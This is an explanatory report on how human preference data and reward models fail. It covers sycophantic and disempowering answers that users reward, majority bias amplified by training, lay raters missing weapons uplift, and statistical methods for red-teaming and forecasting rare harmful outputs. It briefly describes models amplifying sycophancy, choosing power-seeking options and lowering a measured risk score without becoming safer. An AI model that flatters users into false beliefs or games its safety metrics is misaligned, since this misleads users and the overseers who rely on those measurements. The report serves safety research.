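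The result was more mixed when a transcript contained signs that the distortion had actually happened. Approval was still above the baseline when users had adopted a false belief. A person who has come to believe a conspiracy theory, for example, may be grateful. Approval was well below the baseline when users had acted against their own values or accepted a moral judgement that wasn't really theirs, probably because the signs of these harms often included regret, and people can complain about a message they regret. Some users who had sent messages drafted by the model wrote things like "it wasn't me".

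These ratings are limited evidence because each covers a whole conversation rather than one response, and only some users choose to give them. Users also didn't see an alternative response, so we don't know whether they would have preferred one that left the judgement to them.

The reward-model test described earlier did involve a choice between answers. Sharma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 prompts and used the 360 that most often drew disempowering answers from a smaller model instructed to be validating and decisive. They also compared Anthropic's reward model with two artificial ones, one that always chose a disempowering answer when it could and one that always avoided them when it could. As the number of answers to choose from increased, the rate of disempowering answers rose sharply with the first artificial model and fell sharply with the second, but barely changed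 with Anthropic's. Anthropic's model did not reproduce the preference that the thumbs-up ratings suggest, but it did not reliably protect against disempowering answers either.

### Do people simply want to defer?

Sharma and colleagues also suggest that their results may reflect "a robust human desire to defer". If so, people's approval is not a mistake, and a developer who trained a model against it would be overriding what people want.

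One of the study's examples makes this plausible. A user who has a report due at five and hasn't eaten asks the model to "just decide for me". Both responses advise eating and then returning to the report, but one gives firm orders and the other hands the decision back to the user. The reward model scored the orders at 0.84 and the gentler response at −0.14. Many people would still prefer the orders after thinking it over, since the user was hungry and the advice was sound. The grader that classified responses as disempowering was also noisy, and it sometimes classified responses with identical advice differently because one added a phrase like "you know best".

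The argument is much weaker for false beliefs. People who ask whether they are under surveillance generally want to know the truth, even if they prefer the response that confirms their fear.

Asking people again after a week or a month would help distinguish a considered wish to defer from a preference they later regret. This would work best for decisions and messages, because people can see the results. It would be less useful for false beliefs, because most users who had acted on one still believed it at the end of the conversation.

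### Why more of the same feedback makes the error worse

Adding raters helps when their mistakes are unrelated, because the mistakes tend to cancel out, but it makes the majority vote less accurate when most raters prefer the harmful response. If each rater independently has a 40% chance of choosing the safe response, a majority of 11 raters will choose it about 25% of the time, and a majority of 101 raters only about 2% of the time.

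A reward model trained on these choices learns to score the harmful response higher. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 60–40 split corresponds to a reward difference of $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$, and collecting more comparisons only makes the estimate of that difference more precise.

The language model can then turn a modest preference among raters into an almost constant habit. Developers usually train it to earn high rewards while penalising it for moving too far from its starting behaviour. If $\beta$ is the strength of that penalty, $\pi_0$ the starting probabilities and $\pi$ the probabilities after ideal training, then for a harmful response $H$ and a safe response $S$:

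$$\frac{\pi(H)}{\pi(S)} = \frac{\pi_0(H)}{\pi_0(S)} \, e^{(r_H-r_S)/\beta}$$

Suppose the two responses start out equally likely and $\beta$ is 0.1, the value Chehbouni and colleagues used. A difference of 0.41 makes the harmful response about 58 times as likely as the safe one. The model would choose it 98% of the time, although only 60% of raters preferred it. Real training doesn't reach this theoretical result, but it shifts the model in the same direction.

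*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how biased comparisons produce a biased reward, which then affects the trained model's behaviour. It cites earlier findings that some forms of sycophancy become stronger after RLHF, but notes that researchers often can't tell whether the reward, the optimisation method or both are responsible. It proposes changing the training to prevent the model from agreeing with users' opinions more than it did before, while keeping it otherwise as close as possible to the normally trained model.

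The evidence that this has happened with disempowerment is incomplete. Sharma and colleagues found that the potential for it became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. But they don't attribute the rise to training, because the users who gave ratings may have changed over that period or become more willing to discuss personal problems. Their reward-model test also showed no strong preference for disempowering answers. The calculation above assumes that most comparisons favour the harmful response, which nobody has shown for the comparisons used to train Claude.

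### Harms a lay rater cannot recognise

Even careful, unbiased raters can miss harms that take expertise to spot. Almost anyone can recognise a threat or a racial slur, but far fewer people can tell whether a program contains a security flaw, whether a drug dose is ten times too high, or whether a technical answer would really help someone build a weapon. This last harm is called uplift, meaning the extra ability a person gains from the model's help.

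Suppose a red-teaming rater without scientific training compares two replies to a weapons question. One uses alarming language but gives instructions that would not work, while the other is dry, accurate and useful to an attacker. The rater could easily pick the alarming reply as more harmful, and the dataset would record the dangerous one as preferred. If one of the replies were a refusal, the rater would need no expertise to choose correctly. Lay judgement is therefore most likely to fail when both replies engage with the request, or when the request looks like an ordinary scientific question and the rater doesn't suspect any danger.

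Bai and colleagues chose intuitive and familiar tasks because they expected human feedback to be most useful where people have good intuitions that are hard to turn into rules. Raters are unlikely to have good intuitions about whether a reply would help someone build a weapon. Bai and colleagues also didn't expect their raters to do much fact-checking, and found that raters often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work. Raters who miss a dead link, which takes seconds to check, are unlikely to catch an error that takes specialist knowledge to see.

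The same paper provides the closest available comparison of lay and better-informed judgement. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if choices between two replies were random. Bai and colleagues called this poor compared with similar projects. But the researchers were not specialists in medicine or weapons, and the figure doesn't separate severe harms from matters of taste. It shows that the crowdworkers' choices often differed from those of the people who designed the task, but it doesn't show which group was right.

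Studies suggest that AI judges label some types of harm more reliably than others. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found that language models were unreliable at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, but better at recognising overt harms such as violence. Lay raters may well show the same pattern, although the study didn't test them.

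Agreement between judges doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (2025), large language models gave harmfulness ratings that were consistent with one another but not with those of students or experts. Vishnubhotla and colleagues, by contrast, found high disagreement among their AI judges, so whether models agree seems to depend on the task.

None of these studies asked lay people and weapons specialists to judge the same responses, so the claim that lay raters would miss dangerous help with weapons is an inference. The inference is strong because a rater would have to know whether the information was correct and how much it would help an attacker. Specialists would still make mistakes, and even clinicians often disagree about the same response, but a specialist can at least check whether a technical answer would work. Adding more lay raters may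 not solve the problem, because they could all miss the same danger. Some harms depend more on values than on technical facts, and raters from different cultures may disagree about those without any of them lacking expertise.

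## Why are the preferences of many cultures missing?

Most raters who compare AI responses come from a few countries, work in English and follow one organisation's instructions. Training then averages their choices into a single score that mostly reflects the largest group. Recruiting a wider range of raters would help, but those with different values would still often have nothing suitable to choose, because the candidate responses tend to express the same values.

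### Who the raters are

The table below covers five datasets whose makers have published details. Two of them, InstructGPT's data and Helpful and Harmless, appeared in earlier sections. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety dataset from Peking University that people and AI models labelled together. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recorded conversations about values and controversial subjects with people from many countries. Community Alignment is the five-country dataset that Zhang and colleagues built at Meta.

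| Dataset | Comparisons | Raters | Raters' countries | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 6 to 36 on each of 33,000 prompts | About 40 | Mostly the US and Southeast Asia | Over 96% English |
| Helpful and Harmless | 169,352 | 115 | Mostly the US | English |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 166,800 | Over 28 | Not identifiable from the data | English |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | 75 countries of birth, but over 40% of raters from the US or UK | 99% English |
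| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | India 1,192, Brazil 703, US 672, Italy 531, France 505 | 66% Hindi, Portuguese, Italian or French; the rest English |

The comparison counts are not quite equivalent, because a comparison in InstructGPT's data is between two responses, while one in PRISM or Community Alignment can involve up to four.

The number of raters can also be misleading, because a few workers made most of the comparisons in Helpful and Harmless. According to Zhang and colleagues, neither that dataset nor PKU-SafeRLHF records who made each choice, so users of the data can't tell whether a response was preferred by one group or by many.

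Unusually, most of the Community Alignment dataset is not in English. Zhang and colleagues knew of only one other open multilingual dataset of human preferences, OpenAssistant, which is mostly in English and Spanish.

### Recruitment through a few platforms

Developers usually find raters through online labour platforms, whose workers don't represent the world's population. For Helpful and Harmless, Anthropic invited US-based workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and hired others through the freelancing site Upwork. It chose workers largely by the quality of their writing, which probably favoured people whose English seemed good to American researchers.

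OpenAI hired raters through Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and Ouyang and colleagues designed a screening test partly to find people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. Such raters may notice an obvious insult to a group they don't belong to, but they are much less likely to know how a devout family in another country would want a chatbot to talk about a death.

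Researchers who try to recruit more widely are limited by the same platforms. PRISM recruited its raters through Prolific, which supplies participants for studies. Kirk and colleagues found that Prolific's workers outside the US and UK were heavily concentrated in Europe and North America. They could get samples matched to the census only for the US and UK, and they acknowledge that including these samples tilted PRISM towards two countries that AI research already over-represents. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) note in *PLURAL* that more than 65% of PRISM's raters are white. When Agarwal and colleagues later wanted people in five countries to judge a model's answers, they had to leave out Malaysia and Zimbabwe because Prolific had too few participants there.

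Even when a country appears in the table, its raters may be unlike most of its people. About 82% of Community Alignment's Indian raters had completed post-secondary education, and 69% were men. Raters over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. Zhang and colleagues aimed to match each country's users of generative AI. They later selected subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance education.

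### English as the working language

PRISM accepted only English speakers, so each of its 75 countries is represented only by people who could talk to a chatbot in English. Community Alignment's raters could compare responses in Hindi or Portuguese, but the company that recruited them still screened for some proficiency in English. Raters had to read the task instructions in English and explain their choices in English so that managers could check the quality of their work. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not represent places where people speak no English.

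Working in English also narrows the range of candidate responses, because some models' answers reflect different values in different languages. Zhang and colleagues asked a small open-weight Llama model from Meta to introduce a paper on the importance of Wikipedia. Its English answer praised civic engagement, accessibility and inclusivity, while its Hindi answer stressed free access, neutrality, accuracy and saving time. In their wider tests, some models' answers shifted towards traditional and survival values in Hindi, but most answers in French, Italian and Portuguese were similar to those in English.

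Translation alone is not a reliable solution. Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier research which found that models built for particular regions could learn the local language and still reflect American values.

### Instructions written by one organisation

OpenAI wrote detailed instructions for each task, trained its raters and answered their questions in a shared chat room. For potentially harmful requests, it told raters to put helpfulness to the user first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they evaluated the finished models. Either order is a moral choice, and raters were supposed to follow it even if they disagreed. Ouyang and colleagues say their method aligned the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their raters and researchers, rather than to human values in general.

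The wording of a safety category can also favour one society's view of harm. PKU-SafeRLHF's 19 categories include "disrupting public order" and "endangering national security". A message encouraging people to join an unauthorised march might count as disrupting public order in one country and as ordinary politics in another. The dataset also grades harm by severity, and Ji and colleagues drew its levels from sources such as the US Congress, the American film industry's trade association, a European rating system for games and Anthropic's safety policy.

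Without instructions, raters may understand the task differently and make noisier choices. But instructions also make agreement between raters hard to interpret. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which could mean that they shared the same values or that they had learned to apply OpenAI's.

PRISM and Community Alignment avoid part of this problem by asking raters for their own opinions, but the organisers still influence what people give opinions about. For Community Alignment's preset prompts, Zhang and colleagues had a Llama model write requests but told it to avoid politics, health, hate speech and human rights, among other subjects. These are some of the subjects on which cultures probably differ most. Raters could raise them in their own prompts, but each of those prompts has only one person's judgement, so they provide little evidence about disagreement.

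### Averaging over raters

Return to the user who is struggling with a loss, and suppose that response A offers secular comfort and response B offers religious comfort. A majority group supplies 95% of the raters, and 80% of its members prefer A. A minority group supplies the other 5%, and only 10% of its members prefer A. The share of all raters who prefer A is

$$0.95 \times 0.80 + 0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.765$$

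The reward model has to describe everyone with one difference in reward, $d = r_A - r_B$. Its average loss on these comparisons is

$$-0.765\,\log \sigma(d) - 0.235\,\log(1-\sigma(d))$$

which is smallest when $\sigma(d) = 0.765$. Solving for $d$ gives

$$d = \ln\frac{0.765}{0.235} \approx +1.18$$

The minority's choices alone would have given a difference of $\ln(0.10/0.90) \approx -2.20$, a strong preference for B. The next table shows the effect of increasing the minority's share of the raters.

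| Minority's share of raters | Raters who prefer A | Fitted difference in reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | +1.39 |
| 5% | 76.5% | +1.18 |
| 20% | 66% | +0.66 |
| 43% | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 45% | −0.20 |
| 100% | 10% | −2.20 |

If the minority makes up 5% of the raters, A's advantage in the reward model falls only from 1.39 to 1.18. The group would need to make up about 43% of the raters to reduce that advantage to zero.

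Later training exaggerates the result. Under the formula for ideal training in the previous section, with $\beta = 0.1$ and both responses equally likely at the start, a difference of 1.18 makes A more than 100,000 times as likely as B. The model would almost never give the religious reply, even to users from a group in which 90% of people want it.

Developers could easily miss this failure, because getting the minority's usual preference backwards lowers overall accuracy by only four percentage points. A reward model that always predicts A would match about 76.5% of the choices. A model that was given each rater's group, and predicted A for the majority and B for the minority, would match about 80.5%.

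With equal numbers of raters from each group, the reward model switches to slightly favouring B, although four in five people in one group prefer A. Any single ranking of these two responses will disappoint many people. A developer could avoid this by giving different users different answers, but the reward model usually receives only the prompt and the response. It can learn to score religious comfort more highly when the prompt is in Hindi or mentions a temple, but a plain English sentence about loss contains no such clue. Kirk and colleagues warn that combining raters indiscriminately treats the hidden circumstances of particular people as universal.

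### Candidate responses that are too alike

The averaging example assumes that raters saw both kinds of comfort, but often they would not have. To test this, Zhang and colleagues surveyed people about the responses they preferred, then checked whether language models produced similar ones.

The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people for the survey, in nationally representative samples of 3,000 each from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with public speaking, and each person saw 20 of them. Every prompt came with four responses: two from opposite ends of a value scale, one balanced between them, and Llama 3.3 70B's default answer. For 70% of the prompts, the scale was one of the two on the Inglehart-Welzel map. Choosing a secular or self-expression response scored 1, a balanced one 0.5, and a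 traditional or survival one 0. A person's position on each scale was their average score.

The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and had a judge based on GPT-4o compare each answer with the balanced response that people had seen. Almost every model's English answers fell in the secular and self-expression quadrant. The models' answers matched only 41% of people's preference scores. Zhang and colleagues took the lowest score that any model received on each scale and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. If the lowest scores had been 0.6 and 0.7, for example, a person at 0.5 and 0.9 would not have counted as matched. The 41% is therefore not the share of people who were satisfied with the models' answers.

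There are several reasons to treat it as a rough estimate:

- **Missing choices.** The main analysis left out every case in which someone chose Llama's default answer. People in the US did so 61% of the time, compared with 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices because the default usually expressed secular or self-expression values, which gave that side two options out of four. But the exclusion also hides how often people were happy with an ordinary model answer.
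- **Few choices per person.** If the prompts were divided evenly between the two scales, each person saw about seven for each. After the exclusion, a typical American's position on a scale would rest on about three choices. Some of the variation among people is therefore probably chance, while each model's score averages over many more answers.
- **Different scoring for models.** The judge almost never declared a tie, so an answer only slightly more secular than the balanced one scored a full 1. A person who preferred the balanced response scored 0.5. This probably made the models look more extreme than they were.
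- **An imperfect judge.** It agreed with the researchers' own labels on 80% to 91% of the survey responses, depending on the language and scale.

The survey also gives some reason to doubt that the missing preferences belong to particular countries. The distributions of scores were very similar in all five countries, and the two value scales explained differences within countries but not between them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is because their prompts were mundane, whereas the World Values Survey asks about subjects such as God and abortion. At least for everyday requests, the preferences that models neglect are common in both the US and India.

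A simpler result from the same study avoids most of the problems with the 41%. Raters usually see at most four responses, so the researchers checked sets of four answers from each model to the same prompt. They report that 60% to 80% of the sets included no traditional or survival response. Their averages across models are slightly different, with a traditional response in 15% of sets and a survival response in 30%. On either set of figures, a rater who wanted such a response usually couldn't choose one.

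Sampling more answers is an inefficient remedy. If every prompt were equally likely to produce a traditional answer, the 15% rate for sets of four would mean that each answer had about a 4% chance of being traditional. A developer would then need 74 answers to have a 95% chance of getting at least one. Prompts with a lower chance than average would need even more. Developers can also raise a model's temperature, which makes its choice of words more random, but Zhang and colleagues found that this did not consistently widen the range of values in the answers. When a user said they were procrastinating and wanted to chat, GPT-4o at a high temperature cheerfully agreed in all four answers, each time asking what was on the user's mind or what they were putting off.

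Using many different models didn't solve the problem either. In another experiment, the researchers replaced human raters with an AI judge that always chose the most traditional response available. They trained two Llama models on its choices by direct preference optimisation, then measured how often each trained model's answers were more traditional than the original model's, where 50% means no change.

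| Source of the candidate responses | Smaller model (8B) | Larger model (70B) |
|---|---|---|
| One model, answering independently | 49% | 50% |
| 21 models, answering independently | 56% | 53% |
| One model, writing four deliberately varied responses together | 81% | 82% |

The first two rows show almost no learning, although every choice came from a judge with a consistent preference for tradition. The last row used negatively correlated sampling, in which a model writes the candidates together so that they express different values. Because the prompts and the judge were the same throughout, the differences between rows must come from the candidates. The same judge chose the responses and measured success, so the experiment doesn't show that traditional people would like the trained model's answers.

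The 21 models in the original comparison included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. The leading models of late 2026 may give more varied answers, but datasets collected with older models will still lack the preferences of many cultures.

### Do models only need to be asked?

One objection is that these missing preferences don't matter much, because language models are trained on religious, conservative and communal writing from all over the world. On this view, a model can already comfort a devout user, who only has to ask.

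Models can usually express a range of values when asked. For example, a model will probably write a prayer if a user requests one. When Zhang and colleagues needed traditional and survival responses for their survey, they got them by asking Llama 3.3 70B for answers reflecting different perspectives on a value scale. They conclude that models have learned about other values but favour only some of them by default.

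Less explicit requests work poorly. In one test, the researchers gave the two Llama models ten examples of the answers a user had preferred and asked them to match that user's taste. When the examples came from a judge that favoured tradition, the models' new answers were more traditional than their usual ones only 49% to 58% of the time, depending on the model and the source of the examples. With examples chosen for survival values, the range was 40% to 53%. The technique worked best for self-expression values, which the models already favoured, reaching 77% and 86% when the examples came from deliberately varied candidates.

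Telling a model where the user is from doesn't help much either. Agarwal and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B and 900 practical dilemmas, such as whether to give employees equal bonuses or reward the best performers. An AI judge scored the answers on nine cultural dimensions from GLOBE, a study of middle managers in 62 societies. The researchers measured the average gap between the model's scores and those of each of five countries. Adding a statement such as "The user is from India" reduced the gap by only 1.4% to 6.3%, and none of the reductions was statistically significant. Giving the model the country's scores on the nine dimensions had inconsistent effects and often didn't reduce the gap, even though its answers were being compared with those same scores.

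Training worked better than a short instruction. Agarwal and colleagues turned answers from a large international values survey into synthetic comparisons and used them to train a separate version of the model for each country. The gap fell by between 15.7% for Japan and 27.7% for India, which suggests that comparisons can change a model's behaviour in ways that a short instruction does not. However, the model was small, and a more capable one might follow the instruction better. The researchers were also testing their own dataset. The trained versions remained much more alike than the countries they were meant to represent, preserving only about 18% of the variation between them.

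Even a model that followed such instructions perfectly would need to be given the right one, and someone who has just lost a parent is unlikely to begin by describing their views on religion and authority. A developer could supply the user's country automatically, but Zhang and colleagues found a wide range of preferences in every country they surveyed. A model that gave every Indian user a traditional answer would fail the many who wanted a secular one, and Agarwal and colleagues warn that treating people as typical of their country risks stereotyping them.

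## How can the gap in rare harms be measured?

Researchers can look for a gap in the preference dataset, in the reward model's scores for test pairs written by experts, and in the trained language model's behaviour. For dangerous advice about drug doses, an auditor can count the dataset's prompts about doses and note how harmful the responses are. A pharmacist can write pairs of answers, one with a safe dose and one with a lethal dose, and check whether the reward model scores the safe answer higher. Testers can ask the language model many questions about doses and record how often it recommends a lethal dose.

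A good result at one level doesn't guarantee a good result at the others. A dataset can contain thousands of relevant prompts with bad labels, as the audit of Helpful and Harmless found. A reward model can rank every expert pair correctly and still have little effect, because the language model rarely gives lethal advice during training and there is almost nothing to penalise. The language model may also produce a kind of bad answer that no expert thought to write, and the reward model may score it too highly.

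Good behaviour doesn't prove that the data is sound, either. The developer may have prevented the failure by other means, such as synthetic data or an output filter. Another model trained on the same comparisons without those protections could still fail. Behaviour matters most for deciding whether to release a model, while the other two levels help a developer work out what to fix.

### Counting what a dataset contains

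The simplest audit sorts prompts by type of harm and by severity, then counts the prompts in each combination. Counting by type alone can hide a gap. A dataset might have 5,000 prompts about drugs, with 4,990 about recreational use and only ten about a dose that could kill. The auditor should also count the comparisons in which a severely harmful response lost to an acceptable one, because those comparisons train a reward model to reject the harm.

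Reading a random sample is enough to measure common harms but not rare ones. If an auditor reads 3,000 randomly chosen prompts and finds none about lethal doses, the rule of three shows only that such prompts probably make up less than one in 1,000 of the dataset. A dataset of 150,000 prompts could still contain nearly 150 of them.

The broadest count of public safety data is *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of 144 open datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024. Most are collections of test prompts rather than preference datasets. The reviewers found two main gaps: 113 of the datasets are entirely in English, and very few contain natural conversations between users and language models. About half of the datasets are handwritten, but mostly by the researchers who published them. Many newer datasets contain jailbreaks, which resemble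 what a skilled attacker would write but not what a vulnerable person who means no harm would.

There is also far more material for testing models than for improving them. Evaluation is the only intended use of 112 datasets, while just six consist of good example conversations made for training. The number of datasets also overstates how varied they are. Of the 59 published in 2024, 34 took some or all of their material from older datasets, and the reused material can't cover harms that the older datasets missed.

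The review sorts datasets by purpose, such as bias or broad safety, and its findings don't show how many cover grave harms, but they do suggest that coverage is patchy. Röttger and colleagues considered none of nine popular benchmarks (standard sets of tests) truly comprehensive. TrustLLM, which had the broadest safety coverage of the nine, did not test for knowledge of chemical weapons, although another benchmark did.

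### Estimating the types nobody has seen

An auditor can count only the types of harm that appear on a list. The Good-Turing estimate gives an idea of how much the list leaves out. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953, reporting on work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. The usual illustration comes from ecology. A zoologist who has observed $n$ animals wants to know the chance that the next one will belong to a new species. If $\Phi_1$ is the number of species seen exactly once, the estimate, as *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) defines it, is

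$$\widehat{M}_0 = \frac{\Phi_1}{n}$$

Suppose a red team has recorded 1,000 successful attacks on a model and sorted them by type, and 20 of the attacks belong to types seen only once. The estimate is that about 2% (20/1,000) of further attacks like these will be of new types. If one of the 1,000 attacks were removed at random, there would be a 2% chance that it was the only one of its type, and so would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 999. The next attack should have about the same chance of being of a new type.

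*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a bound on the estimate's error that holds for any distribution of types. With 1,000 attacks, the bound guarantees only that the true figure is within about 16 percentage points of the estimate at 95% confidence, so if the estimate is 2%, the true figure could be as high as 18%. Tightening the bound to one percentage point would take roughly 260,000 attacks. The error is usually much smaller than the bound, but a red team shouldn't treat 2% as exact.

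A related method, the Good-Toulmin estimator, predicts how many new types a further round of attacks would reveal. It works well if the new round is no larger than the first, but can become unstable if it is larger, because the formula raises the ratio of the two sample sizes to increasing powers. A team with 1,000 attacks could use it to decide whether another 1,000 would be worthwhile, but not to predict how many new types a million users will find.

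No published study appears to apply Good-Turing estimation to red-teaming. The idea is plausible, since *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (2026) cites "STADS: Software Testing as Species Discovery". But the formula assumes that attacks are independent draws from a fixed distribution, while red-teamers copy attacks that worked for colleagues and drop those that stop working. The estimate also depends on how finely researchers divide the types. If every dangerous chemical counts as its own type, there will be many more types seen once than if all chemicals count as one.

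Even a perfect estimate would not measure severity, since the missing 2% could be new ways to make a model swear or to get help with a weapon. The estimate would also leave out attacks that nobody on the team tries. A team without a biologist might find almost no new types after a month and conclude that its work was finished. A high estimate is therefore more informative than a low one, because it shows that the search is incomplete, while a low one may only show that the team keeps searching in the same place.

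### Testing the reward model on expert pairs

Expert-made pairs don't require waiting for a harm to turn up, because a specialist can write an example of it. The hard part is making sure that the reward model picks the safe answer because it is safe. If the pharmacist's safe answers are all longer and more polite than the lethal ones, a reward model could score perfectly by favoring length and politeness, even if it can't distinguish a safe dose from a lethal one. The two answers should match in length and tone, and in some pairs the dangerous one should be more pleasant to read.

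The result also needs to be broken down by severity, because good overall accuracy can hide failures on the few severe pairs. If the set of severe pairs is small, the error rate on them remains very uncertain. Even 300 correct answers out of 300 are compatible with a true error rate of 1%.

Ranking the answers correctly may not be enough either. Under the formula for ideal training given earlier, with $\beta = 0.1$ and two answers that start out equally likely, a reward difference of 1 in favor of the safe answer makes it about 22,000 times as likely as the dangerous one. A difference of 0.1 also ranks the answers correctly, but it makes the safe answer only 2.7 times as likely, so the model would still choose the dangerous one about 27% of the time. A useful test therefore measures the size of the difference as well as its direction.

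RewardBench, a public benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI, tests reward models on prepared pairs of responses. These pairs can't cover every answer a language model will produce in training. Sharma and colleagues came closer to real training by having a reward model choose among answers that Claude had written.

### Forecasting the worst query

Testers can measure a model's behaviour by counting its failures on realistic prompts or by red-teaming it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between these methods: direct testing shows how probable failures are but can't measure very small probabilities, while automated red-teaming finds extreme failures but doesn't show how probable they are.

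Jones and colleagues try to get round this by measuring how close each query comes to causing a failure. Two queries may both produce a refusal every time a tester tries them, although one has a harmful answer in a thousand and the other one in a billion. The method uses that difference to forecast the elicitation probability of the worst query in a much larger set:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of each test query. Testers can sample many answers and count the harmful ones. A cheaper option is to calculate the probability that the model gives to one specified harmful answer.
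2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, using natural logarithms. A higher score means a higher risk.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. In a test of 1,000 queries, roughly one query in 1,000 reaches the highest score, two in 1,000 reach the second highest, and so on.
4. Plot the logarithm of that rarity against the score and fit a straight line through the ten points.
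5. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima such as record floods. For many distributions, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three standard patterns. In one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of values above a high threshold falls in nearly a straight line as the threshold rises. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect this pattern for their scores but don't prove it must hold.

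Let $Q(n)$ be the score that one query in $n$ exceeds. The fitted line then gives

$$\log \frac{1}{n} = a\,Q(n) + b$$

Since $\log(1/n) = -\log n$, rearranging gives the forecast:

$$Q(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

The paper's version of this last line has $\log n - b$, which appears to be a sign error. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) use the same method in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* and write the forecast with a plus sign.

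For a simplified example with two points instead of ten, suppose the highest elicitation probability is one in a million among 100 queries and one in 10,000 among 1,000 queries. The line through these points has $a \approx -5.68$ and $b \approx -19.5$, and extending it gives the last two rows of the table.

| Queries | Highest $p$ | $-\log p$ | Score $\psi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 | 13.8 | −2.63 |
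| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 9.2 | −2.22 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.002 | 6.1 | −1.81 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 0.017 | 4.1 | −1.41 |

Each tenfold increase in queries multiplies $-\log p$ by two-thirds. The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore have about a 1.7% chance of producing a harmful answer, and someone who sent it 40 times would have roughly an even chance of getting one. With the minus sign printed in the paper, the formula would give 99.6% instead of 1.7%, and it would not reproduce the two points used to fit the line.

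The same line can also be used to forecast the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%, and the chance of at least one harmful answer across the whole deployment. That chance can be high even if no single query is likely to produce a harmful answer. If 100,000 queries each have a one-in-100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

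### How accurate are the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the method on their queries about dangerous substances, mostly using proxies for a harmful answer. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of sample sizes, the share was 72% and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If those two figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

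For safety, an underestimate is worse than an overestimate. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which Jones and colleagues call the log-normal baseline, fits a bell curve to all the scores rather than a line to the highest ten. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time.

They also ran a smaller test that came closer to real misuse, sampling at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries and checking whether each answer contained a key word. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. In another experiment, they varied the instructions that a developer might give a model and forecast how likely it was to choose power-seeking and similar options in multiple-choice questions. When no instruction in the test set had made the model favour the bad option, the forecasts were off by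 an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the baseline.

All of these tests assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. A developer can approximate the deployment distribution with records of past conversations or a small trial release, but attackers change their methods once they learn what works. The tests also extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in deployment requires six.

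Results on real prompts are less encouraging. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast for 2,050 prompts based on 250 prompts was too low by a factor of about 60.

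They explain why the forecast can be too high or too low. Chance tends to raise it, because the highest score in a small test is usually rarer than its rank suggests, which makes the line too steep. A tail that bends away from the straight line can raise or lower it. But if deployment contains a rare, dangerous kind of query that the test set lacks, the forecast will be too low, sometimes by a lot.

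The third problem can arise even when the test and deployment sets come from the same distribution. In one of their experiments, an especially effective kind of attack made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test set contains none, the line describes only the ordinary prompts. Jones and colleagues may have got better results because they generated all their queries about a given substance from the same instructions, which probably made the queries more alike than real users' prompts.

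This limitation matters for catastrophic harms because the worst request a model ever receives may be unlike anything in the test set. This conclusion extrapolates from the experiments, which tested a mild harm, an offensive first word, in models that were not leading commercial ones.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its worst cases fall close to the line. They tested a version of this training that changed one small model very little. On the toxic prompts, it cut the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of 3.2, and the forecasts improved for 33 of 40 sets of prompts not used in training. They caution that a model might learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by moving the bad content later in its reply.

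### Measuring rare answers to a single query

Forecasting requires a good estimate of each query's elicitation probability, and one answer per query is far too few to provide it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 313 harmful questions without any jailbreak. They first took the single answer each model gives when it always picks its most likely next word, then sampled 10,000 answers to each question.

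| Model | Questions with a harmful answer: one answer | Questions with at least one harmful answer: 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
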